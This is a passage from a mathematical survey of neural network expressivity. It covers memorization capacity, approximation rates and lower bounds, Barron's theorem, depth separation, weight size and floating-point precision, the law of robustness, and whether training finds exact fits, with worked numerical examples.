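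Madden extends the √n order to other activations. For one output, a fixed number of inputs and large n, networks with at least two hidden layers and a continuously differentiable activation need about √(2n) neurons. Twice as many are enough for generic data if the activation has a convergent power series around some point and is not a polynomial there. For n = 50,000, this is about 632 neurons, far more than the 34 that are enough in one hidden layer when d is 3,072. Comparing 2√(2n) with 2n/d shows that the deeper construction saves neurons only if d is below √(n/2), about 158 here.

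These networks still have at least n parameters. The lower bound from Sard's theorem no longer applies if the labels come from a finite set of classes. In that case, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) show in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* that √n parameters are enough, up to logarithmic factors. They assume that the points lie in a bounded region and are separated by a minimum distance, and that d is at most of order √n. Their network has 12 neurons per layer and about √n layers.

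The network works like a compressed lookup table. Its first layers project the points onto a line and spread them out so that each has a different whole-number part. The network then divides the line into about √n intervals and, for each interval, stores the positions and labels of all its points as the binary digits of two long numbers. For example, the four binary labels 1, 0, 1 and 1 become 1011, the binary form of 11. The remaining layers extract the stored positions one after another, compare each with the input, and output the matching label. This encoding keeps the network small but requires high precision, since each weight may need on the order of √n bits.

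No ReLU network can do this with substantially fewer parameters, because the VC dimension of a network with p parameters is at most of order p². *Shattering All Sets of K Points in 'General Position' Requires (k-1)/2 Parameters* (Sontag, 1997) shows that, for certain analytic activations, networks with p parameters cannot produce every two-class labelling of some sets of 2p + 2 points, even if the points are moved slightly. Without a minimum distance between points, even generic data can therefore require about n/2 parameters. With infinitely many possible labels, networks with piecewise polynomial activations need on the order of n parameters, as Siegel notes in *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2023).

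Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, construct ReLU networks with a range of widths W and depths L between the very deep, narrow extreme and the shallow, wide one. Suppose d is fixed, and neither the number of classes nor the inverse of the minimum distance grows faster than a power of n. Then the product WL is of order √n, up to logarithmic factors, so doubling the width roughly halves the depth and leaves the number of neurons unchanged. The number of parameters, however, is of order W²L, or W√n, so it grows with the width. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million points need 100 layers of 10 neurons, with 10,000 parameters, or 10 layers of 100 neurons, with 100,000. If the minimum distance is exponentially small in n, W²L, and hence the number of parameters, must be at least of order n at any depth.

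## How many neurons approximation needs

A network needs at most n neurons to fit n data points exactly, regardless of the number of inputs d. But the number it needs to approximate a function throughout a region may grow exponentially with d.

Suppose the values of the target g at any two inputs differ by at most the distance between those inputs. Mukherjee and Talukdar approximate such a function on the interval from 0 to 1 with a staircase. Ten step neurons, with jumps at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, hold the network's output on each short interval at the value of g at the interval's start, so the error is at most 0.1. With d input variables, an equally fine grid has 10^d cells, or ten billion for d = 10. Mathematicians call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality.

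### Rates for smooth functions

No error bound in terms of the number of neurons, m, can hold for all continuous functions. *Negative results for approximation using single layer and multilayer feedforward neural networks* (2018) proves that, with two or more inputs, one hidden layer and any continuous activation, some continuous functions are arbitrarily hard to approximate. Error bounds are therefore stated for smaller classes of functions, usually the functions on a ball or cube whose partial derivatives up to order s are at most 1 in absolute value.

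If σ is smooth and not a polynomial, m neurons can approximate every function in this class with an error of at most C·m^(−s/d), where C does not depend on the target. The proof approximates the target by a polynomial of degree k, with an error of at most order k^(−s). Hutter counts the neurons by writing a polynomial of degree k in d variables as a sum of about k^(d−1) ridge functions, each a polynomial of degree at most k in one weighted sum of the inputs. Each ridge function takes k + 1 neurons, so the total is of order k^d. With m neurons, the degree can therefore be about m^(1/d), which gives an error of order m^(−s/d).

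Chong (2020) proves in *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks* that C(d + k, k) neurons are enough to approximate any polynomial of degree k in d inputs, to any accuracy and with any continuous non-polynomial activation. With ten inputs, this is 66 neurons for every quadratic function and 184,756 for every polynomial of degree ten. Chong also gives a bound of order ε^(−d) for approximating every continuous function to within error ε. But the polynomial degree needed to reach that error depends on how abruptly the function varies, so this order follows only for functions with a bounded rate of change. For a function that varies like the square root of the distance between inputs, the same argument gives ε^(−2d).

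For C = 1, s = 1, d = 10 and an error of 0.1, the equation m^(−1/10) = 0.1 gives m = 10¹⁰ neurons. Halving the error multiplies this number by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The count is also proportional to C¹⁰, so it is about 10⁷ with C = ½ and about 10¹³ with C = 2. More derivatives reduce the count. For s = 5, the same calculation with C = 1 gives 100 neurons, although C also changes with s.

Only the output weights in this construction depend on the target. However, the older proofs crowd the hidden weights together near zero because they use differences between neurons with nearly equal weights. With one input and 21 neurons, one sufficient condition on the spacing includes a factor of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Li, Mao and Xu's *Sharp Sobolev Approximation on General Domains by Linearized Shallow Networks* (August 2026) removes this crowding for tanh. It combines each of about k^(d−1) weight vectors of length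 1, spread evenly over all directions, with k + 1 biases from a fixed interval. With m of these neurons, the error, measured in mean square, is of order m^(−s/d) for every s > 0. A similar construction works for the logistic function and arctan. Li and colleagues point out that the exponent is not new, and for ReLU with fixed hidden weights they cite a result that covers s only up to (d + 3)/2, or 6.5 with ten inputs.

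### A lower bound for continuous methods

No method whose weights depend continuously on the target can improve on the order m^(−s/d). The proof for s = 1 is short. Divide the unit cube into q^d equal cells and place a tent-shaped function in each, zero on the cell's boundary and rising with slope 1 to a height of 1/(2q) in the middle. Multiply each tent by a number between −1 and 1, with at least one of the numbers equal to 1 or −1. The sum g of the scaled tents has slope at most 1 and maximum absolute value 1/(2q).

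The possible lists of multipliers form the surface of a cube in q^d dimensions. Suppose a method assigns each target fewer than q^d parameters, which vary continuously with the target. Then, by the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, some target g and its opposite −g receive the same parameters and therefore the same network. This network differs from g or from −g by at least 1/(2q) at some point.

With d = 10 and q = 5, the tents are 0.1 high. A continuous method therefore needs at least 5¹⁰ parameters, about 9.8 million, to bring the error below 0.1 for every target. A network with one hidden layer needs about 814,000 neurons to have that many parameters. The argument does not depend on the structure of the network, so the bound on parameters also holds for deeper networks.

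The tents also show why the curse of dimensionality doesn't contradict Pinkus's theorem. With fewer than 5¹⁰ data points, at least one cell has no data point in its interior. If all the labels are zero, the target could be zero everywhere or have a tent of height 0.1 in that cell. By the theorem, n neurons are enough to fit n data points, but n may have to be in the millions to determine such a target to within 0.1.

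### A lower bound for every activation

Without continuity, a weaker lower bound still holds. Every neuron is a ridge function, so m neurons cannot do better than the best sum of m arbitrary ridge functions. Maiorov proves in *Best Approximation by Ridge Functions in Lp-Spaces* (2010) that for d ≥ 2 the worst-case error of the best such sum is of order m^(−s/(d−1)). The exponent contains d − 1 because each ridge function can vary arbitrarily along one direction.

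The proof counts sign patterns. The targets again have a smooth bump in each of q^d cells, with height of order q^(−s). Each bump can be upright or inverted, so there are 2^(q^d) targets. Among polynomials of degree about q, a sum of m ridge functions is determined by m directions and about q coefficients for each. Maiorov shows that if m is less than a small multiple of q^(d−1), these sums produce only a tiny fraction of the sign patterns. Some target therefore differs in sign from every such sum in at least a fixed fraction of the cells, and the error is of order q^(−s), which is m^(−s/(d−1)) when m is of order q^(d−1).

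| Derivatives s | m^(−s/d) = 0.1 | m^(−s/(d−1)) = 0.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁹ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 31,623 |
| 5 | 100 | 63 |

The table gives m for d = 10 and omits constants. Even the best possible activation reduces the count for s = 1 only by a factor of ten. Hard targets are also common. Maiorov, Meir and Ratsaby, in *On the Approximation of Functional Classes Equipped with a Uniform Measure*, define a probability distribution on a similar class and prove that the same order holds for most of its members.

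### An activation that lists the polynomials

An artificial activation attains this lower bound. Every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 is close to a polynomial with rational coefficients, and we can arrange all these polynomials in a list p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on. Let σ follow p₀ from 0 to 1, p₁ from 2 to 3, p₂ from 4 to 5, and join the pieces smoothly in between. Then

σ(t + 2j) = p_j(t) for t between 0 and 1.

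With one input, a single neuron can therefore approximate any continuous function, and its bias selects the approximating polynomial. With d inputs, each neuron can act as almost any ridge function, so m neurons achieve an error of order m^(−s/(d−1)). Hutter notes that such an activation can even increase everywhere and have finite limits on both sides, as the logistic function does. An activation can be smooth and have an ordinary-looking graph but still be impractical.

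This activation is useless for training because similar functions can be far apart in the list. The constants 1, ½, ⅓, … converge to 0, but their positions in the list grow without limit because only finitely many functions come before any given position. There are 201⁶, or about 66 trillion, polynomials of degree at most five whose coefficients are multiples of 0.01 between −1 and 1. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. To move from one polynomial to a slightly better one, it might have to shift the bias past trillions of unrelated polynomials, most of them much worse.

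Hutter therefore requires the weights to change continuously with the target, and the approximation error is then again of order m^(−s/d). *Neural Network Approximation* describes a milder form of the same trade-off for deep ReLU networks, which can approximate some classes of functions with fewer parameters than older methods, but with less numerical stability.

### Barron's theorem

In 1993 Andrew Barron found a class of functions for which the rate does not depend on d. Write the target as a sum of waves,

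g(x) = ∫ A(ω) cos(ω·x + θ(ω)) dω,

where A(ω) ≥ 0 is the amplitude of the wave with frequency vector ω and θ(ω) is its phase. The class consists of the functions for which

C = ∫ |ω| A(ω) dω

is finite, which limits the total strength of the rapid waves. On a ball of radius r, a network of m sigmoid neurons and an output bias can approximate such a function with a root-mean-square error of at most 2rC/√m. If r and C are both 1, an error of 0.1 takes 400 neurons, in ten dimensions or in a thousand.

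The proof uses random sampling. On the ball, each wave is a weighted average of step functions along its direction, apart from a constant and a scale factor proportional to |ω|. The target is then an average of infinitely many scaled steps. If we draw m of them at random, their average has an expected squared error of order C²/m. At least one such draw has a squared error no larger than the expected value, and sigmoid neurons can approximate the steps.

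Barron's bound is consistent with the earlier lower bounds because the hard targets in those bounds either lie outside the class or have a very large C. For q^d tents with random signs, C is of order q^(d/2), so Barron's bound guarantees an error below the height of the tents only with more than q^d neurons. Measuring average error does not explain the difference, since Maiorov's bound also applies to average errors.

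Functions with s derivatives belong to Barron's class if s is more than d/2 + 1, but for them the older rate m^(−s/d) is already faster than m^(−1/2). C can also be finite and still grow with d. For the bell-shaped function exp(−|x|²/2), C is about √d. With ten inputs it is 3.1, and on a ball of radius 1 the bound gives about 3,800 neurons for an error of 0.1.

Adapting the hidden weights to the target is essential for Barron's functions. In *Comparison of Worst Case Errors in Linear and Neural Network Approximation*, Kůrková and Sanguineti (2002) recall Barron's result that if a method fixes m functions in advance and adjusts only their coefficients, its worst error on this class cannot fall faster than order m^(−1/d). A fixed hidden layer is such a method, so it suffers from the curse of dimensionality on Barron's class, although it reaches the best continuous rate for functions with s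 derivatives. According to Mukherjee and Talukdar, Makovoz later improved Barron's exponent from −1/2 to −1/2 − 1/(2d), with matching lower bounds. With ten inputs, the exponent changes only from −0.5 to −0.55.

### What a second hidden layer adds

With two or more inputs, a network with one hidden layer cannot be zero outside a bounded region unless it is zero everywhere, as Hutter notes, because each neuron is constant at right angles to its weights. Within a given region it can approximate a local bump, but only by making many neurons cancel. Two hidden layers of step neurons can mark a box exactly. The function

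step(Σ [step(x_i − a_i) + step(b_i − x_i)] − 2d + ½)

equals 1 if every coordinate x_i lies between a_i and b_i, and 0 otherwise. Each of the 2d inner neurons checks one side of the box, and the outer neuron checks that all of them output 1. With ten inputs, this takes 21 neurons.

In 2016, Eldan and Shamir constructed functions that two hidden layers can express with a number of neurons polynomial in d. They proved that one hidden layer needs exponentially many neurons to approximate the same functions, even to a certain fixed accuracy. The functions depend only on the length of x, so the first of two hidden layers can approximate the squares x_i² one coordinate at a time, and the second can apply a function of one variable to their sum. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron consists of waves in a single direction. The waves that make up these functions are spread over all directions,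 and in high dimensions a moderate number of neurons covers only a tiny fraction of those directions.

The advantage can continue to grow beyond two layers. On the interval from 0 to 1, the function

2·ReLU(t) − 4·ReLU(t − ½)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it 20 times in succession takes 40 neurons in 20 layers and gives a zigzag with 2²⁰, or about a million, straight pieces. One hidden layer of ReLU neurons needs more than a million neurons to reproduce it, since each neuron adds at most one kink. Telgarsky used functions of this kind to prove that deep networks can be exponentially smaller than shallower ones. These examples concern specially chosen targets. For the class of all functions with s bounded derivatives, the lower bound for continuous methods remains at any depth.

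### Networks of fixed size

If the weights may jump as the target changes, two hidden layers can do something impossible for one. In 1999 Maiorov and Pinkus proved that, for a suitable smooth, increasing activation, a network with two hidden layers and a fixed number of neurons can approximate every continuous function on a cube to any accuracy. Only the weights change with the target and the accuracy. Their proof builds on Kolmogorov's superposition theorem, which writes any continuous function of d variables as

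f(x) = Σ g(λ₁φ_i(x₁) + … + λ_dφ_i(x_d)), with i = 1, …, 2d + 1.

The functions φ_i and the numbers λ_j are the same for every f, and only g depends on f. Each function on the right has one variable, so a few neurons with an artificial activation can approximate it. For ten inputs, Hutter's version has 903 neurons in the first layer and 43 in the second.

The original paper gives a count of 9d + 3 neurons for d inputs, or 93 for ten. Cheng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity*, explain that the network is a sum of subnetworks, each with its own first layer, and that the original count includes only one of these layers. A full count is of order d².

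Their paper, dated November 2026, also shows that the smallest possible number of neurons for d ≥ 2 inputs is d + 1, whatever the depth, so ten inputs need 11 neurons. With fewer than d neurons in the first layer, the network is constant along some direction and cannot approximate a function that varies in that direction. A network with only d neurons in total must therefore have them all in one hidden layer, and one hidden layer of fixed size is not enough. The network that attains d + 1 uses a piecewise constant activation that contains every possible table of digits. The jumps are needed at least for d = 2, where three neurons are not enough with any continuous activation.

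With two more neurons, Cheng and colleagues replace this activation with a much simpler one:

σ(t) = 2^t − 1 for t < 0, and t rounded down to a whole number for t ≥ 0.

The network divides the cube into cells and stores a rounded value of the target for each cell as one digit of a long whole number A. The first hidden layer, with d neurons, rounds down the coordinates, and a weighted sum of the results gives the cell's number r. One neuron in the second layer computes the power B^(−r), up to a factor and a constant, where B is the base of the digits. Two neurons in the third layer round down A/B^r and A/B^(r+1), and the output layer subtracts B times the second result from the first. In base 10, with A = 2718 and r = 1, this gives 271 − 10·27 = 1, the second digit from the right.

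Earlier fixed-size networks with similarly simple activations needed on the order of d² neurons if they used a single activation, and their proofs gave no formula for the weights. The new construction gives every weight explicitly. Cheng and colleagues tested the d + 1 version in exact arithmetic on six functions of two or three variables, and every error was within the guaranteed limit. They present their results as being about what the networks can represent, not about training. For targets with a bounded rate of change, the length of the stored number must grow at least in proportion to ε^(−d) as the allowed error ε shrinks, so the curse of dimensionality still applies to storage.

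## The size and precision of the weights

Pinkus's theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist as real numbers, but it doesn't limit their size or the number of digits they need. Computers store numbers with a fixed number of digits, so they may be unable to run a network that the theorem guarantees.

### Close points and steep functions

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, |f(x) − f(x′)|/|x − x′|, over all pairs of different inputs. If two data points a distance δ apart have labels 0 and 1, every function that fits them has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1/δ.

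A network can only be this steep if its weights are large. Suppose that the slope of σ never exceeds 1 in absolute value, as with ReLU and tanh. When x moves a distance of 1, neuron j changes the output by at most |c_j||w_j|, so

|c₁||w₁| + … + |c_m||w_m| ≥ 1/δ.

For δ = 0.001, the sum must be at least 1,000. This sum can be spread over more neurons, but the biases do not contribute to it.

Pinkus's proof projects all the data onto one line, which can also bring distant points close together. If n numbers are spread at random over an interval of length 1, the closest two are on average 1/(n² − 1) apart, which is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for n = 50,000. If two points that close have labels 0 and 1, the network's output must rise between them with a slope of about 2.5 billion, however far apart the original data points are.

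### When an invertible matrix is not enough

The Vandermonde proof takes derivatives at hidden weight zero, so the neurons it suggests have hidden weights close to zero. Write these weights as hλ₁, …, hλ_n with a small h, and expand the hidden-layer matrix in powers of h:

H_ij = σ(hλ_j t_i + b_j) = Σ h^k · t_i^k · λ_j^k σ^(k)(b_j)/k!, with k = 0, 1, 2, ….

The term for each k has rank 1, so H needs at least n of these terms to be invertible. The n largest have the factors 1, h, …, h^(n−1), and to leading order the determinant is a constant times their product, h^(n(n−1)/2). For n = 10 the exponent is 45, so shrinking the hidden weights tenfold multiplies the determinant by 10⁻⁴⁵.

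The condition number of H is a better measure of lost precision than the determinant, which can be small without doing harm. If every neuron's output were ten times smaller, the determinant for n = 10 would shrink by a factor of 10¹⁰, but output weights ten times larger would make up for it. Multiplying a list of output weights by H stretches or shrinks the list by a factor that depends on its direction, and the condition number is the largest such factor divided by the smallest. When we solve Hc = y, the relative error in the output weights c can be as large as the relative error in the labels y times the condition number. Here the factors are of order 1, h, …, h⁹, so shrinking the hidden weights tenfold multiplies the condition number by about 10⁹. A 64-bit floating-point number holds about 16 decimal digits, and a condition number of 10⁹ can make nine of them inaccurate.

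Inaccurate output weights can still give a good fit, because a good solver can find weights that are individually wrong but together nearly satisfy the equations. The fit suffers when large terms have to cancel. The network of three exponential neurons that approximates t² has output weights 1/h², −2/h² and 1/h². For h = 0.0001, its error at t = 1 would be less than a billionth in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven decimal digits, two of the terms are close to 100 million, where neighbouring numbers are 8 apart. The computed output between −1 and 1 is therefore always a multiple of 8, although t² is at most 1. Even the best choice of h in this arithmetic, around 0.04, gives an error on the order of 10⁻⁴.

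The triangular matrix in the ReLU recipe is much better conditioned. For n equally spaced points and thresholds, its condition number grows only in proportion to n², reaching about a million for n = 1,000.

Random hidden weights do not avoid the problem. According to *Statistical Inference with Ill-Conditioned Random Weight Neural Network Sieves* (2026), the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the neurons' outputs tends to zero as neurons are added, because the new neurons are increasingly redundant. *Spectral Stability of Pseudoinverse-Based Extreme Learning Machine* (2026) notes that iterative solvers can stagnate on such matrices, whereas a singular value decomposition makes it possible to drop the directions with very small factors. Dropping them keeps the output weights moderate, but the network can no longer exactly fit labels that depend on those directions.

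### Total weight

Bubeck and colleagues measure the size of all the weights together by the total weight,

W(f) = Σ |c_j| √(|w_j|² + b_j²).

They prove that if the slope of σ is at most 1, W(f) must be at least √n/8 for some sets of n points on the unit sphere with labels −1 and 1. The bound holds for any number of neurons, and even for networks that only halve the squared error of the constant function 0. For 50,000 points, the bound is about 28.

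The proof uses random labels. For a network with an error this small, Σ y_i f(x_i) must be at least n/4. On average, a single neuron of weight 1 contributes at most 2√n to this sum, even if we choose it after seeing the labels. The total weight must therefore be at least √n/8.

The ReLU network made of thin slabs needs only about 4n/d neurons, but its total weight is far above this bound. A hyperplane through d random data points typically has another data point within a distance of order 1/(n√d), so the slab must be extremely thin and its weights extremely large. The total weight is at least of order n²/√d. For 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, ignoring constants, this is 45 million, while √n is 224.

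Bubeck and colleagues also construct a network with about n/(dε) neurons and a total weight of order √n, up to logarithmic factors. They add neurons in small groups, choosing each group to correlate with the remaining error. The data points must be nearly at right angles to each other, and the fit is only approximate, with a mean squared error of at most ε when each point's squared error is capped at 1. A network can therefore have both few neurons and small weights, at least when the data are well spread and an approximate fit is enough.

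Limits on the weights also rule out some extreme constructions. With a suitable sawtooth-like activation, a constant number of neurons can fit any number of generic points to within a fixed accuracy. *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2020) calls such constructions fragile and shows that a network can fit at most on the order of md·log d points if the weights grow at most like a power of d and the outputs must clear the boundary between two classes by a margin that is not too small.

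### The law of robustness

The total weight can be large even when the function is smooth, because the contributions of different neurons can cancel or act in different places. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, therefore bound the Lipschitz constant itself. For a model with p parameters that fits n noisy labels, they prove that

Lip(f) ≥ order of √(nd/p),

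up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise and the quality of the fit.

The theorem rests on three main assumptions. First, the size of the parameters may grow at most polynomially in n and d. Second, the labels must contain noise, and the model must fit them more closely than the noise level, so it partly memorizes the noise. Third, the input distribution must satisfy isoperimetry, which means a function with a moderate Lipschitz constant is almost constant on most of the inputs. For instance, a single coordinate of a point on the unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions can be anything from −1 to 1, but its typical size is only 1/√d, or about 0.018.

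Suppose that the labels are −1 or 1 at random, and fix one function with Lipschitz constant L. By isoperimetry, the function is almost constant, so for at least one of the two labels, the probability that it equals that label is at most about exp(−d/L²). About half of the n points have that label, so the probability that the function fits all of them is at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent. A model with p bounded parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithms. For one of them to have a fair chance of fitting the data, p must be at least nd/L², and solving for L gives the law.

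For 50,000 random points on the sphere in 3,072 dimensions, a model with 50,000 parameters must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order 55. With the 154 million parameters of Pinkus's network, or about nd, the bound falls to about 1 and no longer rules out a smooth fit. But Pinkus's proof gives every neuron the same direction. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, reports that for random points on a sphere with random labels, such networks have a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of √n or d, whichever is smaller, however many neurons they have. For the 50,000 points, this bound is of order 224.

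If the neurons can point in different directions, n of them are enough for a smooth fit. Shmalo uses 2n ReLU neurons for data points on the unit sphere with |x_i·x_j| ≤ 1/8, a condition that random points satisfy with high probability once d exceeds a constant times log n. Half of these neurons are always zero on the sphere, which leaves

f(x) = Σ 4y_i ReLU(x_i·x − ¾).

At x = x_i, neuron i outputs ¼ and all the others output 0, so f(x_i) = y_i. Each neuron is active only within about 41 degrees of its own data point, and the points are at least 83 degrees apart, so the active regions do not overlap. The Lipschitz constant on the sphere is below 5 for all labels between −1 and 1. But the total weight is 5n if every label is −1 or 1, which is far above √n.

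Bubeck and Sellke also show that the limit on the size of the parameters is necessary for networks with two hidden layers, where the law can fail if the weights are enormous. For one hidden layer and a piecewise linear activation such as ReLU, Shmalo proves the law without this limit, up to a logarithmic factor, for random points on a sphere or from a normal distribution. The creases of ReLU neurons on different hyperplanes can't cancel, so a large crease makes the function steep regardless of the other neurons. Smooth neurons have no creases, and two of them with huge opposite output weights can almost cancel and leave a gentle function, so the question is still open for most smooth activations.

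Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with experiments on MNIST, in what they call a "highly speculative" discussion. The images have 784 pixels but vary in far fewer independent ways. If their effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law predicts that a smooth fit takes between one million and ten million parameters. In the experiments, networks became robust to small changes in the images at between 200,000 and three million parameters. This roughly matches the prediction, but it is a weak test because the prediction depends on which effective dimension one chooses.

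### The same label in a ball around each point

Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, define robustness differently. Let 2ε be the smallest distance between two data points with different labels. The network must output each data point's label everywhere within a distance ρε of that point, where ρ is between 0 and 1. For ReLU networks of any depth and labels from finitely many classes, the following numbers of parameters are enough, ignoring constants, logarithms and the parameters needed just to connect the inputs.

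| Robustness ratio ρ | Sufficient number of parameters |
|---|---|
| up to 1/(5n√d) | √n |
| from 1/(5n√d) to 1/(5√d) | n·d^(1/4)·ρ^(1/2) |
| from 1/(5√d) to 1 | n·d²·ρ⁴ |

A very small ball requires no extra parameters, because fitting the points alone takes √n. With 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, however, the first row of the table covers ratios only up to about 7 × 10⁻⁸, and the second up to 0.0036.

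For larger balls, the known bounds are far apart. At ρ = ½, the last row gives about 30 billion parameters, while the lower bound of Kim and colleagues is about 2.4 million. They also show that for some datasets the first hidden layer needs at least ρ² min(n − 1, d) neurons, which is 768 here. The network of Vardi and colleagues has 12 neurons per layer, which is too few. It projects the data onto a line, where balls that are separate in the original space can overlap.

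A network that is robust in this sense can still be steep between the balls. The two closest balls with different labels are 2ε(1 − ρ) apart, so if the classes are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the Lipschitz constant is at least 1/(2ε(1 − ρ)). This bound grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

### Counting bits

There are Cⁿ ways to label n points with C classes, so a labelling carries n·log₂C bits of information. A network with p parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(pb) different settings. To produce every labelling, it therefore needs

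pb ≥ n·log₂C.

For 50,000 images in ten classes, the right-hand side is about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes. Pinkus's network with 16-bit weights uses about 15,000 times as much storage. A network with only √n ≈ 224 parameters would need at least 742 bits per parameter. With 16-bit weights, no network with fewer than 10,381 parameters can produce all the labellings, whatever its depth or activation.

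The same counting argument gives a simple version of the lower bound for real labels. If the labels can be any numbers in the format used for the weights, each label carries as many bits as each weight, so the network needs at least n parameters.

For approximation, too, a network can use fewer parameters if each one is longer. Cheng and colleagues compare several constructions. For two inputs, a target with a bounded rate of change and an error of 0.01, their formulas give the following orders of magnitude, ignoring constants.

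| Network | Parameters | Bits in the longest |
|---|---:|---:|
| shallow ReLU | 10,000 | 7 |
| very deep ReLU | 100 | 100 |
| three neurons with a special activation | 9 | 10,000 |

No standard number format can store the 10,000-bit parameter in the last row.

### What survives in floating-point arithmetic

A floating-point number consists of a sign, a fixed number of binary digits and a power of two. After every addition or multiplication, the computer rounds the result to the nearest such number. *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the danger of this rounding with the expression (1/δ)·(1 + δ − 1). It equals 1, but if δ is small enough, the computer rounds 1 + δ to 1 and returns 0. Many proofs about exact fits and approximation use such differences divided by a small number.

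Other constructions still work in ordinary floating-point formats. Park and colleagues prove that, for fixed d, step and ReLU networks with on the order of n parameters can fit any n distinct points in these formats. The ReLU result requires a mild condition on the inputs. Both kinds of network can also approximate any continuous function on the unit cube as closely as the rounding of the outputs allows.

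Floating-point networks can do more in one respect than networks that use real numbers, because they have only finitely many possible inputs between −1 and 1. Approximating a function there means fitting a finite, though enormous, table. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee et al., 2025) proves that networks can exactly match the rounded values of any function at these inputs, even if the function is discontinuous. The theorem covers ReLU, GELU, tanh and the logistic function, provided the computer rounds each activation's value correctly.

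It even covers the identity, σ(t) = t, a polynomial that yields only affine functions in exact arithmetic. The identity works here because rounding is not linear. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the representable numbers between 2²³ and 2²⁴ are 1 apart, so adding 2²³ to 0.3 and then subtracting it gives 0, while doing the same to 0.7 gives 1. A neuron with the identity activation and a large bias can therefore act as a step function.

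The condition on the activation also changes. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any two different inputs, some neuron in the first layer must give different outputs. Pinkus's theorem covers the cosine, cosh and the Gaussian because they are not polynomials, but their correctly rounded versions do not meet this condition on a wide range of inputs. To give different outputs for 0 and the smallest positive number, a neuron needs a bias close to zero, because adding such a tiny number to a larger bias has no effect. Near zero, however, these activations are so flat that their rounded values are all 1. Larger hidden weights would help, but they would cause overflow at the largest inputs.

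For most commonly used activations, including ReLU, GELU, tanh and SiLU, the 2026 theorem guarantees that a network can represent every function on a very wide range of floating-point inputs. It holds for any fixed order of additions, which matters because graphics processors do not simply add from left to right. In formats such as 16-bit and 32-bit, it also holds when the computed activations have small errors. With these activations, there is therefore still a network that fits any given finite dataset exactly. But the general construction uses three hidden layers, so it does not show that n neurons in a single hidden layer are still enough.

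## Whether training finds the weights that the theorem promises

An exact fit with n neurons can be easy to find. We can draw the hidden weights and biases at random, then solve the linear system Hc = y for the output weights. But people usually train all the weights at once by gradient descent, and Pinkus's theorem does not guarantee that this method finds an exact fit.

### Random hidden weights

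Tanh, the logistic function and GELU are analytic, meaning that they have a convergent power series around every point. If σ is analytic and not a polynomial, then with n neurons the determinant of H is an analytic function of the hidden weights and biases. By Pinkus's theorem, this determinant is not zero everywhere, so the set of weights and biases where it is zero has zero volume. Hidden weights and biases drawn from a normal distribution therefore make H invertible with probability one, for any n distinct data points. Madden and Thrampoulidis prove a version without biases, which holds for generic data. The same reasoning supports Sartori and Antsaklis's claim that almost any hidden weights work, at least for tanh.

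The method can fail for ReLU. Suppose the data points are 0 and 1, and there are two neurons ReLU(wx + b), with w and b drawn from a standard normal distribution. A neuron is zero at both points if b ≤ 0 and w + b ≤ 0, which has probability 3/8. Its column in H is then zero, so H is singular. H is also singular if both neurons are positive at the same point and zero at the other. The total probability that H is singular is 41/64, or about 64%. With ten neurons, the probability that H has rank below 2 falls to about 0.25%.

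Constantinescu and Popescu prove a guarantee that also covers ReLU. If the number of neurons is at least a constant times n log n/λ, a random hidden layer has rank n with probability at least 1 − n^(−100). Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the n-by-n matrix whose entries are the averages of σ(w·x_i + b)σ(w·x_j + b) over random w and b. It is positive for distinct points but small if two of them are close, so the required width is of order n log n only if λ does not shrink as n grows. The proof discards neurons with very large outputs, which can lower the smallest eigenvalue, so it may establish the result only for a larger width than stated. According to Constantinescu and Popescu, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi had earlier needed on the order of n log² n neurons, for smooth activations with a bounded derivative.

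This is the Extreme Learning Machine that Auricchio and colleagues used. Guang-Bin Huang and collaborators have developed it under that name since the early 2000s. Supporters report that it trains thousands of times faster than gradient descent. Critics object mainly to the name and the claim of novelty. Rosenblatt had described a network with a random, untrained hidden layer in 1962, and others suggested random hidden units again in the late 1980s. Huang replied that his method differed subtly from the earlier ones. Some descriptions of the method allow any nonconstant piecewise continuous activation, which is too broad because it includes the polynomial t².

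### Where gradient descent can stop

Gradient descent on all the weights usually aims to reduce the squared error

E = r₁² + … + r_n², where r_i = f(x_i) − y_i.

It can come to rest only at a stationary point, where every partial derivative of E is zero. The derivative with respect to the output weight c_j is twice the sum of the products r_i H_ij, so at a stationary point

r₁H_1j + … + r_nH_nj = 0 for every neuron j.

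This is a linear relation between the rows of the hidden-layer matrix H. If H has rank n, its rows are independent, so every r_i must be zero. Every stationary point where H has rank n is therefore an exact fit.

The proof of Pinkus's theorem uses the same equation, with numbers μ_i in place of the errors r_i, but there it has to hold for every possible neuron, while at a stationary point it has to hold only for the m neurons in the network. If the error is positive, the proof shows that some other neuron violates the equation. Adding that neuron with a small output weight of the right sign would reduce the error.

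With tanh and at least n neurons, the hidden weights and biases that give H a rank below n have zero volume. This does not rule out training getting stuck there, because gradient descent can converge to a set of zero volume. On x², for example, it converges from every starting point to the minimum, which is a single point.

### A claim about wide networks and its correction

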